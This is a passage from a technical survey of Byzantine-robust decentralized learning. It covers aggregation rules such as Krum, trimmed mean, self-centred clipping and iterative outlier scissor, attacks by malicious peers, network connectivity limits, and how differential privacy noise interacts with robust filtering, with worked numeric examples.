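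Choosing one update wastes the information in the others. MultiKrum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and practitioners usually prefer it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. The paper defines a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee holds. With ten peers, one of them Byzantine, it bounds the coefficient between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with $m = 9$. No rule can have a coefficient below 1/8. The ranges overlap, so the bounds alone do not show that MultiKrum is better here, though experiments generally do.

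### Each peer filters from its own viewpoint

These rules were all made for a server with one list of updates. If every peer in a sparse network applies one of them to its own neighbourhood, the peers may never agree, even if all of them are honest. For example, suppose four peers in a row have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each repeatedly takes the median of its own value and its neighbours'. The second peer gets the median of 0, 0 and 1, which is 0, and the third gets the median of 0, 1 and 1, which is 1. No peer's value ever changes, whereas ordinary gossip averaging would bring all four to 0.5.

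*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) proves that a wide class of server-based rules has this problem. In a random network of 10 honest and 2 Byzantine peers, the coordinate-wise median, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) all performed poorly. Rules designed for gossip use the fact that a peer can trust its own model.

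Self-centred clipping, the rule that echo attacks exploit, is also known as ClippedGossip and comes from He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. Peer $i$ updates its model by

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\big(x_i + \mathrm{clip}_\tau(x_j - x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}_\tau$ shortens any difference longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$. With equal weights and $\tau = 0.2$, a peer holding 1.0 in the five-value example treats 100 as 1.2 and gets 1.04. The peers with 0.9 and 1.1 get 1.02 and 1.06. The attacker still pulls everybody upwards, but only slightly, and the honest peers are closer together than before.

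The difficulty is choosing $\tau$. If it is too large, the attacker has too much influence, and if it is too small, honest peers can't learn from one another. The threshold in He and colleagues' proof depends only on the distances to honest neighbours, so a peer would have to know who is honest to compute it. Their experiments used a different, adaptive threshold. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) criticises this gap between theory and practice and offers a threshold that peers can compute. Gaucher and colleagues also give a computable threshold. With equal weights and at most $f$ Byzantine neighbours, the peer uses the $2f$-th largest distance between its own model and a neighbour's. In the example, a peer holding 1.0 is at distances 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 99 from the others, so $\tau$ is 0.1 and it treats 100 as 1.1. They note that no fixed threshold can work for all inputs.

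Iterative outlier scissor, which Wu and colleagues designed, removes suspicious updates completely. Each peer

1. starts with a trusted set that contains its own model and all its neighbours' models,
2. computes the weighted average of the set,
3. removes the model farthest from that average, but never its own,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has removed as many models as it expects Byzantine neighbours.

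It then moves to the average of what is left. The average must be recomputed after each removal because a large outlier can hide a smaller one. Suppose a second attacker joins the five peers and sends 20. The mean of all six values is 20.7, so 20 is the closest value to the mean, and removing the two farthest values at once would eliminate 100 and 0.9. Iterative outlier scissor first removes only 100. The mean falls to 4.8, which makes 20 the farthest value. Removing it leaves the honest mean, 1.0.

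*On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) compares these two rules with a gossip version of the trimmed mean, in which a peer trims only the values it receives and always keeps its own. The analysis of the trimmed mean assumes that at most half of a peer's neighbours are Byzantine. For iterative outlier scissor, it assumes that the Byzantine neighbours carry less than a third of the total weight, even if they are the most heavily weighted ones.

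The rules differ in how much a peer must learn about its neighbours' updates:

| Rule | Information the peer needs |
|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of all updates |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the sum, the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values |
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, the middle value |
| Krum | The distances between all pairs of updates, then one complete update |
| MultiKrum | The distances between all pairs of updates, then the sum of the selected ones |
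| Self-centred clipping | Each neighbour's distance from the peer's own model, then the weighted sum of the clipped differences |
| Iterative outlier scissor | Each remaining neighbour's distance from the current average, after every removal, then the weighted sum of the remaining models |

Peers that exchange updates in the clear reveal far more than this. A cryptographic protocol could in principle compute only what the rule needs, although comparing hidden numbers is slow. The median suits this approach because a peer can find it by counting how many values fall at or below a threshold. In the example, three of the five values are at most 1.0 and only one is at most 0.95, so the median is above 0.95 and at most 1.0. Krum is a poor fit because it outputs one peer's raw update.

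### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

Real attacks are subtler than sending a value like 100, which is easy to remove. Sign flipping, one of the simplest, sends the honest update with its sign reversed, which moves the model away from the solution. An example in González, Guerraoui and colleagues' *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust rules, shows that this attack can do damage even if the filter removes the malicious value. Three honest peers send 1, 4 and 7 for a parameter, with a mean of 4, and the attacker sends −4. The trimmed mean removes −4 but also the honest 7, so the result is 2.5 instead of 4.

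In an attack called A Little Is Enough, the Byzantine peers send values that fall within the spread of the honest ones. For each parameter, they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values and send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation. If the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the attacker might send 0.9, the same value one honest peer sent, so no filter can distinguish the two. The trimmed mean falls to 0.97, an error of only 0.03, but the attacker pushes in the same direction in every round and the errors add up.

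He and colleagues, like Gaucher and colleagues, counter this with momentum, where each peer uses a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging largely cancels out random variation between rounds, so honest peers' values lie closer together and malicious values are harder to disguise. But momentum can't remove lasting differences between peers' data.

The third attack works because an update can be close to the honest ones and still point the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. This is an honest value and only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it has the opposite sign, so the step makes the model worse.

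To attack Krum, all Byzantine peers send the same small negative multiple of the honest mean. Suppose 20 of 43 peers are Byzantine, so that Krum scores each update by its distances to the 21 nearest others. Each Byzantine update has 19 identical copies at distance zero, so only two distances contribute to its score. An honest update's 21 distances are usually all above zero. Krum can therefore select a Byzantine update even though it is slightly apart from the honest ones. *Fall of Empires* proves that Krum then returns a gradient pointing the wrong way on average if there are enough honest peers and Byzantine peers are nearly as numerous. This attack is also called inner product manipulation, after the mathematical test for whether two directions agree.

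González and colleagues added stronger versions of both attacks to their library. The attacker tries many sizes for its shift and picks the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. In a test with 10 honest peers, 2 attackers and data that differed greatly between peers, the trimmed mean, applied after two preparatory steps, did well against the tuned version of A Little Is Enough but worse against two other attacks. Doing well against one attack is therefore weak evidence that a rule is robust, and the library reports the worst result across all the attacks tested.

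### Different messages to different neighbours

All of these attacks work against a server too. Without a server, a Byzantine peer can also send different values to different neighbours. If the fifth peer in the first example sends 100 to one honest peer and −100 to another, the first computes a trimmed mean of 1.03 and the second 0.97. Both filters discard the corrupted value, but the peers still get different results.

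He and colleagues introduced the dissensus attack, which uses this to drive honest peers apart. The attacker works out which direction averaging would move each victim and sends it a value on the opposite side. Gaucher and colleagues developed a version called spectral heterogeneity, which finds the two parts of the network with the weakest connection between them and pushes them in opposite directions. In their test with handwritten digits, it damaged ClippedGossip and iterative outlier scissor more than dissensus or A Little Is Enough did, while their own clipping rule held up well.

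Reliable broadcast, a standard tool in distributed computing, forces a sender to tell everybody the same thing. Every peer repeats the value it received to all the others, and accepts a value only if more than $(n+f)/2$ peers have repeated it. Two different values can't both be accepted, because two groups of that size would have more than $f$ peers in common. At least one honest peer would then have repeated both values, which honest peers never do. A further round of messages ensures that if one honest peer accepts a value, all of them do.

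This explains the requirement $n > 3f$. Byzantine peers may stay silent, so the $n-f$ honest peers must be able to get an honest sender's value accepted on their own. They can do so only if $n-f > (n+f)/2$, which simplifies to $n > 3f$. Tolerating one attacker therefore requires at least four peers.

Reliable broadcast requires a lot of communication, since 100 peers would repeat each update 9,900 times, or almost a million times per round for all their updates. It also requires that any peer can reach any other, which a sparse network is meant to avoid. For these reasons, He and colleagues do without it and allow for an attacker that sends a different message over each link. Even where peers can use reliable broadcast, it only makes messages consistent, so an attacker can still send everyone the same corrupted update.

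### How many Byzantine neighbours are too many?

In a sparse network, honest peers also need a path to one another that does not pass through a Byzantine peer. If Byzantine peers separate two groups of honest peers, the Byzantine peers control everything the groups learn about each other, and no rule lets the honest peers train a model on both groups' data.

A weak connection may not be enough either. He and colleagues demonstrate this with two large groups of honest peers, A and B. Within each group, every peer is linked to every other. A single link joins the groups, and one Byzantine peer is linked to both groups. All peers in A hold the value 0.

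- In the first case, all peers in B also hold 0, so the true average is 0. The Byzantine peer pretends to be the entrance to another group whose members all hold 1.
- In the second case, all peers in B hold 1, so the true average is 0.5. The Byzantine peer now pretends to lead to a group whose members hold 0.

In both cases, group A sees one connection to a group of zeros and one to a group of ones. It can't tell which group is real, so it must give the same answer both times, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. The attacker needs only two links, however large the groups are. The argument assumes that peers do not know the layout of the network. He and colleagues recommend adding random links as a remedy.

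Gaucher and colleagues turned this into a general limit. Let $b$ be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest peer, which is simply their number if all links have weight 1. Let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. A useful exchange should leave honest peers closer, on average, to their original mean than they were before. No algorithm can guarantee this for all networks with given values of $b$ and $\mu_2$ if

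$$2b \ge \mu_2 .$$

In a fully connected network, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest peers, which gives the familiar limit of one third Byzantine peers. If a single link joins two groups of ten, $\mu_2$ is at most 0.2, so peers cannot tolerate even one Byzantine neighbour.

Their clipping rule has a guarantee if $4b < \mu_2$, which allows almost a fifth of the peers to be Byzantine in a fully connected network. In one of their test networks, $\mu_2$ was 16, so the guarantee covers up to three Byzantine neighbours per honest peer. No rule can have such a guarantee with eight. A clipping threshold set with knowledge of which peers are honest would reach this limit, but it is not known whether a practical rule can. The guarantee is still a large improvement on the earlier proof for iterative outlier scissor, which by Gaucher and colleagues' calculation covers a Byzantine share of only $1/(9\sqrt{h})$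 with $h$ honest peers, or about 1% if $h$ is 100.

Some networks can exceed the limit without failing, because they are more robust than these two numbers indicate. The attackers' positions also matter, because a network that may tolerate a given number of Byzantine peers when they are spread out may fail if the same number surround a weak point.

More exchanges don't necessarily help. Each one brings the honest peers' values closer together, but it also gives the attackers another chance to shift the honest peers' average. After many exchanges, the honest peers may nearly agree on a value that is farther from their original mean than their starting values were on average.

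### Honest peers that look like attackers

Suppose the five values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and the last comes from a children's hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's. The right answer is 1.4, the mean of all five, if that hospital is honest, and 1.0, the mean of the other four, if it is Byzantine. Because the values are the same either way, any rule is off by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. This ambiguity is why the error bounds contain $G^2$, including those for protocols that also add noise for privacy.

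Rules that work on one parameter at a time can discard what is distinctive in each peer's update. If three honest peers send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model learns nothing from them.

A sparse network makes this worse, because a peer may have only one link to the part of the network with different data. He and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, without attackers, in two groups joined by one link. One group had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, the first group's models reached only 50% accuracy, because their peers discarded the one update from the other group as an outlier. A rule that tests neighbours' models on the peer's own data also reached only 50%, since a model trained on 5 to 9 performs badly on 0 to 4. Self-centred clipping did about as well as plain averaging,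 because it shortens an unusual update instead of discarding it.

Another approach makes the honest updates more alike before filtering them. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, first replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting itself. "Neighbours" here means similar updates, not linked peers. A robust rule then combines these averages. Suppose four honest peers send 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.5, and an attacker sends 10. The trimmed mean alone gives 2. With mixing, each honest value becomes (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 and the attacker's becomes (10 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 4, so the trimmed mean of the new values is 1.5, the same as the honest mean.

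Mixing helps less if the attacker stays close to the honest updates. If it sends −1 instead of 10, the trimmed mean alone gives 1. With mixing, the result is 0.83 or 1.17, depending on how the rule breaks a tie, which is no clear improvement. Mixing does improve the worst-case guarantee. Allouah and colleagues prove that it lowers $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$ for the standard rules, which is the best possible order as long as $f$ is well below $n/2$. However, mixing requires the distances between all pairs of updates, even if the rule that follows does not.

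Bucketing is a simpler alternative that averages updates in small random groups before filtering. It helped He and colleagues' trimmed mean get past 50%, but barely helped the geometric median.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that after a filter removes some participants, certain labels may be rare among the rest, and weighting the remaining participants equally neglects those labels. Their method learns the weights together with the model, and they tested it with up to 40% malicious participants. However, it relies on a server, which also has to collect each participant's current error.

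Some recent work tries to identify Byzantine peers and cut them off permanently. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, note that the earlier gossip rules with a convergence proof all leave an error that never disappears, however long training runs. In their method, peers start training with an existing robust rule. Each peer then sends its neighbours its parameters and two gradients, computed on separate halves of data it has set aside. The neighbours use these to score the peer, and stop accepting its updates if the score is too high. Training then continues on the remaining links without a filter, and the error shrinks towards zero about as fast as it would without attackers.

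This doesn't contradict the limits above, because Zhang and colleagues assume that all honest peers' data come from the same distribution and define a peer with different data as Byzantine. Their method would therefore cut off the children's hospital. It also checks peers only once, so an attacker could behave well during the check and attack afterwards. The check also worsens the conflict with privacy, because it gives every neighbour a peer's exact gradients and the parameters at which the peer computed them, which is what gradient inversion needs.

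## What does privacy noise do to filtering between peers?

Local noise protects the data behind updates that peers exchange without encryption. But it also makes honest updates differ more from one another, which makes malicious ones harder for a filter to detect.

### How much noise does a peer need?

Before adding noise, a peer limits the influence of each record. It computes a separate gradient for every record in its batch, shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and averages the results. After this gradient clipping, replacing one record in a batch of $B$ can move the average by at most $2\tau/B$. The peer then adds Gaussian noise, which is an independent draw from a bell curve for every parameter. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, use the standard formula for the noise's standard deviation:

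$$\sigma = \frac{2\tau\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{B\,\varepsilon}.$$

The noise gives each record $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy for one round. With $\tau = 1$, a batch of 212 records, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

In an unencrypted network, every neighbour sees a peer's individual update, so each peer has to add the full amount of noise to its own. If peers saw only the sum of all updates, each could add a small share of the noise, and the shares together would protect everyone. A peer should also send all neighbours the same noisy update, because if it drew fresh noise for each, 25 colluding neighbours could average their copies and cut the noise to a fifth. The advantage of local noise is that a peer's privacy guarantee holds even if all its neighbours collude or break the protocol.

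Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$ affects every parameter, so in a model with $d$ parameters its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for a million parameters. An honest update has a length of at most 1 before noise is added. Two peers with identical gradients therefore send updates that are about 141 apart.

Suppose the honest gradient is 0.001 for each of a million parameters, so its length is 1, and one of ten peers is Byzantine and sends −0.1 for every parameter. Without noise, this malicious vector would be a hundred times as long as any honest update, and a peer could reject it for its length alone. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each parameter, the honest updates also have a length of about 100. The malicious vector is about 142 away from each of them, and they are about 141 away from one another, so rules based on distance can't single it out. For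 each parameter, −0.1 is only about one standard deviation below the honest mean. The trimmed mean drops it only where it is the smallest of the ten values, which happens for about a fifth of the parameters.

If a peer averages all ten updates, the result for each parameter is −0.0091 on average instead of 0.001, so the model moves in the wrong direction, about nine times as far as it should. The noise left in each parameter's average is larger, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but it is random and largely cancels out over many parameters and rounds, while the attacker pushes in the same direction every time.

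### Must the batch grow with the model?

Guerraoui and colleagues were the first to study this combination theoretically, in a system with a curious server. They started from the condition that researchers then used to prove a rule robust. It requires honest gradients to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient $g$. If $V$ is the variance of the honest gradients before the noise, the condition becomes

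$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d\sigma^2}}{\|g\|} \le k ,$$

where $k$ depends on the rule and on the number of Byzantine peers. One of the most tolerant rules is minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together. With 11 peers, five of them Byzantine, its $k$ is 0.42. In the example with a million parameters, the noise alone brings the left side to 100.

The length of the noise is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/B$, so a peer can offset a larger model by increasing its batch in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that each peer would need more than 5,000 records per step, which they consider impractical. For Krum and the coordinate-wise median, the batch must grow with $\sqrt{nd}$, so adding peers makes the condition harder to meet.

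If the batch stays small, the tolerable share of Byzantine peers has to shrink instead. For the trimmed mean, this share is on the order of $B^2/d$, where $B$ is the batch size and $d$ is the number of parameters. With batches of 50 and a million parameters, $B^2/d$ is 1/400.

They tested the conflict on a very small model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Five of 11 participants were Byzantine, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. The batch size made the difference:

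- With 10 records per batch, training worked without noise or attackers, but noise alone seriously disrupted it.
- With 50 records, training coped with the noise or the attack alone, but the combination noticeably weakened the protection.
- With 500 records, it coped with both at once.

Using both protections therefore required ten times as much data per step as using either one alone. Guerraoui and colleagues describe the conflict between them as hard to resolve in practice, but not strictly impossible.

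The theoretical argument turned out to be too pessimistic. Its condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a rule that violates it may still work. Near the end of training the true gradient approaches zero, so even a tiny amount of noise makes the ratio exceed any $k$. No noisy training run can therefore satisfy the condition throughout, even one that ends very close to the best model.

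Later the same year, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, proved this and relaxed the condition. They require it only while the true gradient is longer than some $\eta$, and show that training then reaches a point where the gradient is about that short. A larger model still does worse, because $\eta^2$ must be at least of the order of

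$$\frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}{B\,m\,\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is the number of training records. But the consequence is now a less accurate model instead of no guarantee at all. In tests on images of digits and clothes, larger batches and a suitable rule gave reasonable accuracy with both protections. A note at the top of the paper calls even this resilience criterion restrictive, and Allouah and colleagues make the same objection. They replaced the criterion with a more general definition of robustness, though they also proved that some loss of accuracy is inevitable.

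### The same problem without a server

Ye and colleagues studied the combination in peer-to-peer learning. Any of their peers may be curious, some are also Byzantine, and the members of each group may collude. In every round, each honest peer $i$

1. draws a random batch of $B$ records from the $s$ records it holds,
2. computes a gradient for each record, clips it to length $\tau$ and averages the results to get $g_i$,
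3. takes a gradient step and adds noise $e_i$, which gives the noisy model $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \gamma g_i + e_i$,
4. sends $\tilde{x}_i$ to all its neighbours,
5. receives their noisy models, along with whatever the Byzantine neighbours send,
6. applies a robust rule to these messages and its own noisy model, and uses the result as its next $x_i$.

The peer uses its own noisy model in the last step too. If it used the clean one, its next message would give its neighbours a second copy of the same gradient with fresh noise.

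The noise has standard deviation $C\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. This has the same effect as adding noise of standard deviation $C$ to the gradient, and $C$ is called the noise level. As the steps get smaller during training, so does the noise. Let $M$ be the greatest length that any record's gradient can have. After clipping, the greatest possible length is $\varphi = \min\{M,\tau\}$. The privacy loss after $K$ rounds is then

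$$\varepsilon = \frac{14\varphi^2 K}{C^2 s^2} + \frac{2\varphi}{C s}\sqrt{14K\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

More noise or more records per peer strengthen the guarantee, and every additional round weakens it.

### Why noise multiplies the damage

Two numbers describe how well a robust rule works in a given network. The contraction constant $\rho$ measures how far a peer's result can be from the average it should have computed. If $\hat{x}_i$ is a weighted average of peer $i$'s own noisy model and those of its honest neighbours, the rule must satisfy

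$$\|\text{result}_i - \hat{x}_i\| \;\le\; \rho \,\max_{j} \|\tilde{x}_j - \hat{x}_i\| ,$$

where $j$ ranges over the same honest peers. The error may be at most $\rho$ times the distance of the farthest honest model from the average.

In the earlier example, with honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and an attacker sending 100, the trimmed mean was off by 0.033, a third of the distance from the honest mean of 1.0 to the farthest honest value. Suppose privacy noise spreads the honest values out to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their mean is still 1, so the noise would do no harm here without an attacker. With the attacker, the trimmed mean drops 0 and 100 and returns 1.33. The error is now ten times as large, even though the attacker sent the same value and the filter discarded it both times.

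The skewness $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly honest peers influence one another. For example, three honest peers might be connected in a row, with each averaging its own model and its neighbours' models with equal weights. The peers at the ends average two models and the middle peer averages three, so the middle peer's model receives a total weight of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 4/3, and each of the others receives 5/6. The skewness is the average squared difference between these totals and 1, which is about 0.06 here. It is zero only when every total is 1. When it is above zero, the network's average drifts towards the data and noise of the more influential peers.

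Ye and colleagues prove that, if clipping never actually shortens a gradient, the error that remains after long training is of the order of

$$(\rho^2 + \chi^2)(\varphi^2 + C^2).$$

The first bracket describes the rule and the network, and the second describes the size of the gradients and the noise. There is no separate $G$ for heterogeneity because $\varphi$ already limits how far apart two honest gradients can be. If there are no Byzantine peers and every peer computes a proper average, the first bracket is zero and the noise only slows training. With Byzantine peers, the first bracket is normally positive, and some of the damage from the noise is permanent. A better rule lets peers add more noise for the same error.

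If clipping does shorten gradients, it adds an error of the order of $(M-\tau)^2$, which is the same for every rule.

The formula understates the effect of the noise because it omits the number of parameters, $d$. In the full bound, $C^2$ appears as $dC^2$, the squared length of the noise. In the paper's experiments, $\varphi$ was 1 and $C$ was at least 0.2. At $C = 0.2$, $C^2$ is only 0.04, much smaller than $\varphi^2$, but $dC^2$ is about 314 because the model had about 7,850 parameters.

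The proof also assumes that the model's error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum and that $\rho$ is very small, below 0.04 with ten honest peers. None of the bounds Ye and colleagues derive for actual rules is nearly that small. Their formula therefore shows what makes the combination better or worse, but doesn't guarantee a particular error in networks like the ones they tested.

### Which rule copes best with noise?

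Ye and colleagues compared the trimmed mean, self-centred clipping and iterative outlier scissor. In a fully connected network with ten honest and two Byzantine peers, their formulas give these upper bounds on $\rho$:

| Rule | If the rule removes every Byzantine message | If some get through |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 1.26 | 4.11 |
| Self-centred clipping | 1.49 (it removes nothing) | 1.49 |
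| Iterative outlier scissor | 0.20 | 5.00 |

The paper's theoretical comparison uses the more favourable bounds, under which iterative outlier scissor clearly does best. The trimmed mean's bound also gets worse as the model or the network grows, because the rule treats each parameter separately. However, if some Byzantine messages get through, which noise makes more likely, iterative outlier scissor has the worst bound of the three. A high upper bound doesn't prove that a rule performs badly, so the theory alone can't show which rule is best under heavy noise.

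The experiments support iterative outlier scissor more strongly. The main test network had 12 peers, two of them Byzantine, and each pair of peers had a 70% chance of being linked. The peers trained a simple classifier on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. In the harder version, each honest peer had images of only one digit. The noise level was 0.2, which gave $\varepsilon = 4.72$ per record with $\delta = 10^{-4}$ after 50,000 rounds.

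Without attackers, noise made little difference to any method. The attacks fell into two groups:

- Three were comparatively mild: random messages, A Little Is Enough, and an "isolating" attack that cancels out everything a victim receives from its honest neighbours. All three rules did much better than plain averaging, but worse than without an attack, and noise increased the loss.
- Two were more damaging: sign flipping, and an attack that shifts each parameter of the honest average against its sign. With the trimmed mean and self-centred clipping, training was unstable without noise and failed with it. Iterative outlier scissor performed well either way.

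This ranking matches the theory. For the test network, the upper bounds on $\rho^2+\chi^2$ were 0.11 for iterative outlier scissor, 2.06 for the trimmed mean and 2.77 for self-centred clipping. The researchers tuned the settings of all three rules for the best results, which gave the rules an advantage over real use, where peers don't know how many of their neighbours are Byzantine.

Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered $\varepsilon$ from 4.72 to 1.77 but also reduced accuracy. Ye and colleagues also tested whether the noise stops gradient inversion. They surrounded one peer with curious neighbours and had it compute its gradients from a single image of a zero. The neighbours recovered the image when the peer sent its models without noise, but not when it added noise.

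The rules ranked the same way in a network of 100 peers, 30 of them Byzantine, but $\varepsilon$ rose to 53.44 at the same noise level of 0.2, which leaves almost no privacy guarantee. The 70 honest peers split the same 60,000 images, so each had about 860 instead of 6,000, and each image had more influence on its owner's updates. When a fixed amount of data is spread over more peers, each peer must therefore add more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

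*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) measures the loss of accuracy in a small test, though with a server and artificial data. Five of 20 participants flipped and doubled their updates. The trimmed mean reached 76.7% accuracy without noise and 65.1% with it, compared with 84.1% for plain averaging without attackers or noise. About 70% of the records belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have beaten the noisy version. The noise was also far too weak for meaningful privacy. By the formula at the start of this section, protecting a participant's whole update with an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 would require noise tens of times as strong, even for a single round.

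Ye and colleagues point out that privacy noise can help against an attacker who only plants a few poisoned training records to make the model fail on chosen inputs. Noise weakens the influence of any small set of records. A Byzantine peer is more dangerous because it can choose a new message in every round.

### Later attempts to reduce the damage

The most direct successor, *ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), changes both the filter and the definition of privacy. Its filter always returns a point inside the convex hull of the honest neighbours' models, which is a weighted average of those models alone. In Ye and colleagues' terms, this makes $\rho$ zero, so the uneven weights are the only remaining source of error.

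This is a big theoretical improvement, but the filter needs a very large number of neighbours when the model has many parameters. With $d$ parameters, fewer than one in $d+1$ of a peer's neighbours may be Byzantine. For a single parameter that means fewer than half, as with the median. For the 7,850-parameter digit classifier, a peer would need more than 7,851 neighbours to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour. The computation also becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. The method may suit problems with a handful of parameters, but not neural networks.

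Liu and colleagues also replace differential privacy with concentrated geo-privacy, which protects similar records more than dissimilar ones. If two possible versions of a patient's record are ten times as far apart, the guarantee allows a hundred times as much leakage about which one the hospital used. This definition needs less noise and no gradient clipping, because small changes in a record change the gradient only slightly. But part of the gain in accuracy comes from weaker protection for patients with unusual records, who may be the easiest to identify.

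More general analyses still find that the two protections interact. The error bound in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) has one term from the noise alone, one from robust aggregation alone, and a third from both together. A better filter or less noise can shrink the third term. In *GISKARD*, Touat and colleagues reduce the noise by letting honest peers share the work of adding it, and by adding it to the counts that peers use to find a median instead of to the updates.

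## Is the conflict between noise and filtering unavoidable?

The 2021 finding that batches must grow with the model depended on one way of proving robustness, so a better algorithm or a better proof might have removed the conflict. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues looked for a limit that no algorithm can beat. They conclude that privacy and robustness each reduce accuracy, and that combining them reduces it further. However, this further loss is small for large models, and their proof of it has a gap.

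### The cost of each protection and of both

Allouah and colleagues study server-based learning with $n$ participants, up to $f$ of them Byzantine. Each participant holds $m$ records, and the model has $d$ parameters. The server is curious, so everything an honest participant sends must be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for each of its records. The error is the amount by which the honest participants' average loss exceeds its minimum. According to their theorem, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

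$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n} ,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, for records scaled to a length of about 1.

- $d/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ is the cost of privacy alone. It remains when nobody is Byzantine. It grows with $d$ because every parameter needs noise, and it shrinks with $n$ because independent noise from many participants partly cancels out.
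- $fG^2/n$ is the cost of robustness alone. It remains when nobody adds noise, and it disappears only if the honest participants' data are alike.
- $f/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$ is the joint cost. It is zero if either protection is unnecessary.

The ratio of the joint term to the privacy term is $f/d$, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine participants and $d$ is the number of parameters. For the digit classifier with 7,850 parameters and two Byzantine participants, that is 1/3,925. The joint term is larger only if there are more Byzantine participants than parameters, which doesn't happen with neural networks.

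The joint cost is usually small compared with the robustness cost too. The ratio of joint cost to robustness cost is $1/(\varepsilon m G)^2$, and the theorem assumes $G$ is at least 1. For a hospital with 1,000 records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the joint cost is therefore at most a ten-thousandth of the robustness cost. It exceeds the robustness cost only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001.

This is the least error that any algorithm must add, and familiar filters may add far more. For the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, Allouah and colleagues note that in the known guarantees, the error from combining privacy with robustness is $d$ times as large, or $f$ times the error from privacy alone instead of $f/d$ times. With ten Byzantine participants ($f = 10$), the guaranteed error from noise would then be about eleven times what privacy alone requires.

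### Reduction to private mean estimation

The proofs use the simplest learning task, in which the best model is the mean of the honest participants' records. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman had already shown that when one organisation publishes the mean of its own $m$ records under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, the squared error is at least of the order of $d\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$. Allouah and colleagues show that an accurate enough distributed algorithm could be turned into a procedure for a single dataset with an error below this limit.

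The bound on the error that privacy adds comes from a case where all $n$ participants hold a copy of the same dataset. The distributed algorithm then estimates the mean of that dataset but uses each record $n$ times, so the total privacy loss is about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in Steinke and Ullman's limit gives $d/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$.

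The limit applies only if the total privacy loss stays below 1, so the theorem requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}} .$$

For ten participants with 1,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ may be at most 0.021, far below the values in most experiments. $\delta$ must also be somewhat smaller than $1/(8nm)$, though not exponentially small. Meaningful privacy requires some upper limit on $\delta$, because with $\delta = 0.01$ a hospital could publish ten of its 1,000 records at random and still satisfy the definition. Allouah and colleagues say that an older proof technique would remove these conditions but give a slightly weaker bound.

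Robustness reduces accuracy because, as in the example of the children's hospital, the algorithm receives the same data whether an unusual participant is honest or Byzantine.

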